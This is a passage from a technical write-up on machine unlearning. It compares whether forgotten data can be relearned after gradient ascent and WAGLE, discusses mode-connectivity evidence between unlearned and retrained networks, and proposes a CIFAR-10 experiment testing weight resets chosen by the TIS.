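Their experiments with 100 successive deletion requests reveal more. The table shows gradient ascent at two learning rates. The last column gives the average distance the centre of each layer's signals had moved before relearning, measured along the original model's two main directions of variation.

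| Learning rate | Forgotten text: original, unlearned, relearned | Retained text: original, unlearned, relearned | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 78.9%, 9.1%, 80.0% | 65.5%, 6.2%, 65.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 78.9%, 0%, 2.1% | 65.5%, 0%, 1.8% | 133.2 |

Relearning used only the forgotten text, but at the lower learning rate it also restored accuracy on the retained text. A brief pass through other documents could hardly have taught the model this ability from scratch, so most of it must have survived. At the higher rate, the model did not recover, but it had also lost nearly everything else. Accuracy had collapsed in both models, even though the distances differed more than tenfold.

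Xu and colleagues also tested WAGLE, which updates selected influential weights. After 50 requests, accuracy on the forgotten text had fallen to 37.8%. Training on retained text raised it to 46.9%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. In a second test, training on unrelated text raised it only from 27.8% to 31.5%. The researchers call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The result is encouraging for methods that select weights, but neither test retrained the model on the forgotten text. Accuracy on the retained text also remained 7 to 12 points below the original.

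A reset network could be recoverable in the same way, since the August networks regained most of their test accuracy in one epoch. Comparing each layer's signals with those of the original network and several retrained networks would show whether the reset also preserved structure specific to the forgotten data.

### Paths between networks

Two networks can perform equally well with very different weights. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂, and its loss is (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)². The loss is zero at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), but it is 1 at (0, 0), halfway along the straight line between them. This rise in loss is called a barrier. Two networks with no barrier between them have linear mode connectivity, which researchers often take as a sign that they work in similar ways.

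Cheng and Amiri (2026) applied this idea to unlearning in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*. They checked whether the loss rose on retained data or fell on forgotten data at 16 evenly spaced points along each path. Their language-model experiments covered five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU.

Measures of forgetting usually changed unevenly along straight paths between unlearned and retrained models, even when the models at both ends performed about equally well on other material. Only NPO had a smooth path. Cheng and Amiri conclude that most approximate methods are "mechanistically distinct from retraining", meaning that they reach similar outputs through different internal calculations.

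However, a smooth path does not show that influence has gone. On the same set of fictitious authors, Chen and colleagues found that NPO's extraction strength rose from 0.126 to 0.331 after training on both groups of data, while their control's rose only from 0.064 to 0.071.

A barrier is also weak evidence that influence remains. In the example with *w*₁ and *w*₂, the networks at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same output for every input because the two sign changes cancel. Larger networks have many such equivalent settings of their weights, so even two retrained networks can have a barrier between them if they start from different random values. The barrier between two retrained networks is the control, and only a clearly higher barrier between the unlearned and retrained networks would suggest a difference due to unlearning.

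Cheng and Amiri also trained curved paths between pairs of unlearned models. The average barrier in their forgetting measures was at most 3.0 when the models differed only in their random seeds, but reached 8.1 when one used a first-order optimiser and the other a second-order one. The training procedure can therefore change which solution unlearning reaches, even with the same objective.

One smooth path connected two models that had unlearned news articles with RMU. Models along the path hardly differed in their ability to repeat the articles or answer questions about them, but their privacy scores, based on membership inference, ranged from −100 to +100, where 0 is ideal. Two models can therefore perform similarly on accuracy tests and still differ greatly in how easily someone could detect the forgotten data.

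Because a reset network differs from the original only in the reset weights, a test could move those weights gradually back to their original values and measure accuracy on the forgotten data along the way. If moving them a tenth of the way back restored most of that accuracy, the reset would be fragile. If accuracy returned only near the end, small later changes would be less likely to undo the reset.

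### An experiment for score-based resets

None of these studies tested a network reset by the TIS. The closest evidence on image networks comes from Liu and colleagues. After Fisher masking, their networks took about as long to relearn a class as a retrained network did. But they had trained the whole network on retained data after masking, so their result doesn't show what happens when most weights stay frozen.

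A direct test could use the CIFAR-10 networks from the October experiments. For each of five random seeds, the researchers would train an original network and two retrained ones from the same initial values. The two retrained networks would differ only in the order of their batches. At removal percentages of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the researchers would then reset weights chosen by TIS in one copy of the original and weights chosen at random in another, with equal numbers per layer. A larger random reset that gives the same test accuracy as the TIS reset would separate the effect of choosing weights from the effect of general damage.

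The researchers would make two versions of each reset network, retraining only the reset weights in one and every weight in the other, for the same number of steps. They would then run the same relearning tests on these networks and on the networks retrained from scratch. One test would use only retained images. The other would use half of the forgotten images, and the researchers would measure accuracy on the other half and on new images with the same mixture of classes. If a reset network improved more than the networks retrained from scratch on the unused forgotten images, but not on the new ones, it would probably still hold information about individual training images.

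If the weights left in place carry that information, the networks with frozen weights should relearn faster than the retrained ones, and the gap should shrink as the removal percentage rises. Retraining every weight should also reduce the gap, unless the retained data cannot correct the remaining errors. If the TIS finds the right weights, its resets should leave a smaller gap than random resets with the same test accuracy.

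The experiment would need to compute the curvatures only once per seed, and Balordi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks took about 11 minutes to retrain, so the whole experiment might take a day or two on similar equipment. The same networks could also be used to compare internal signals and paths. The differences within each retrained pair would show how much variation to expect from training alone.
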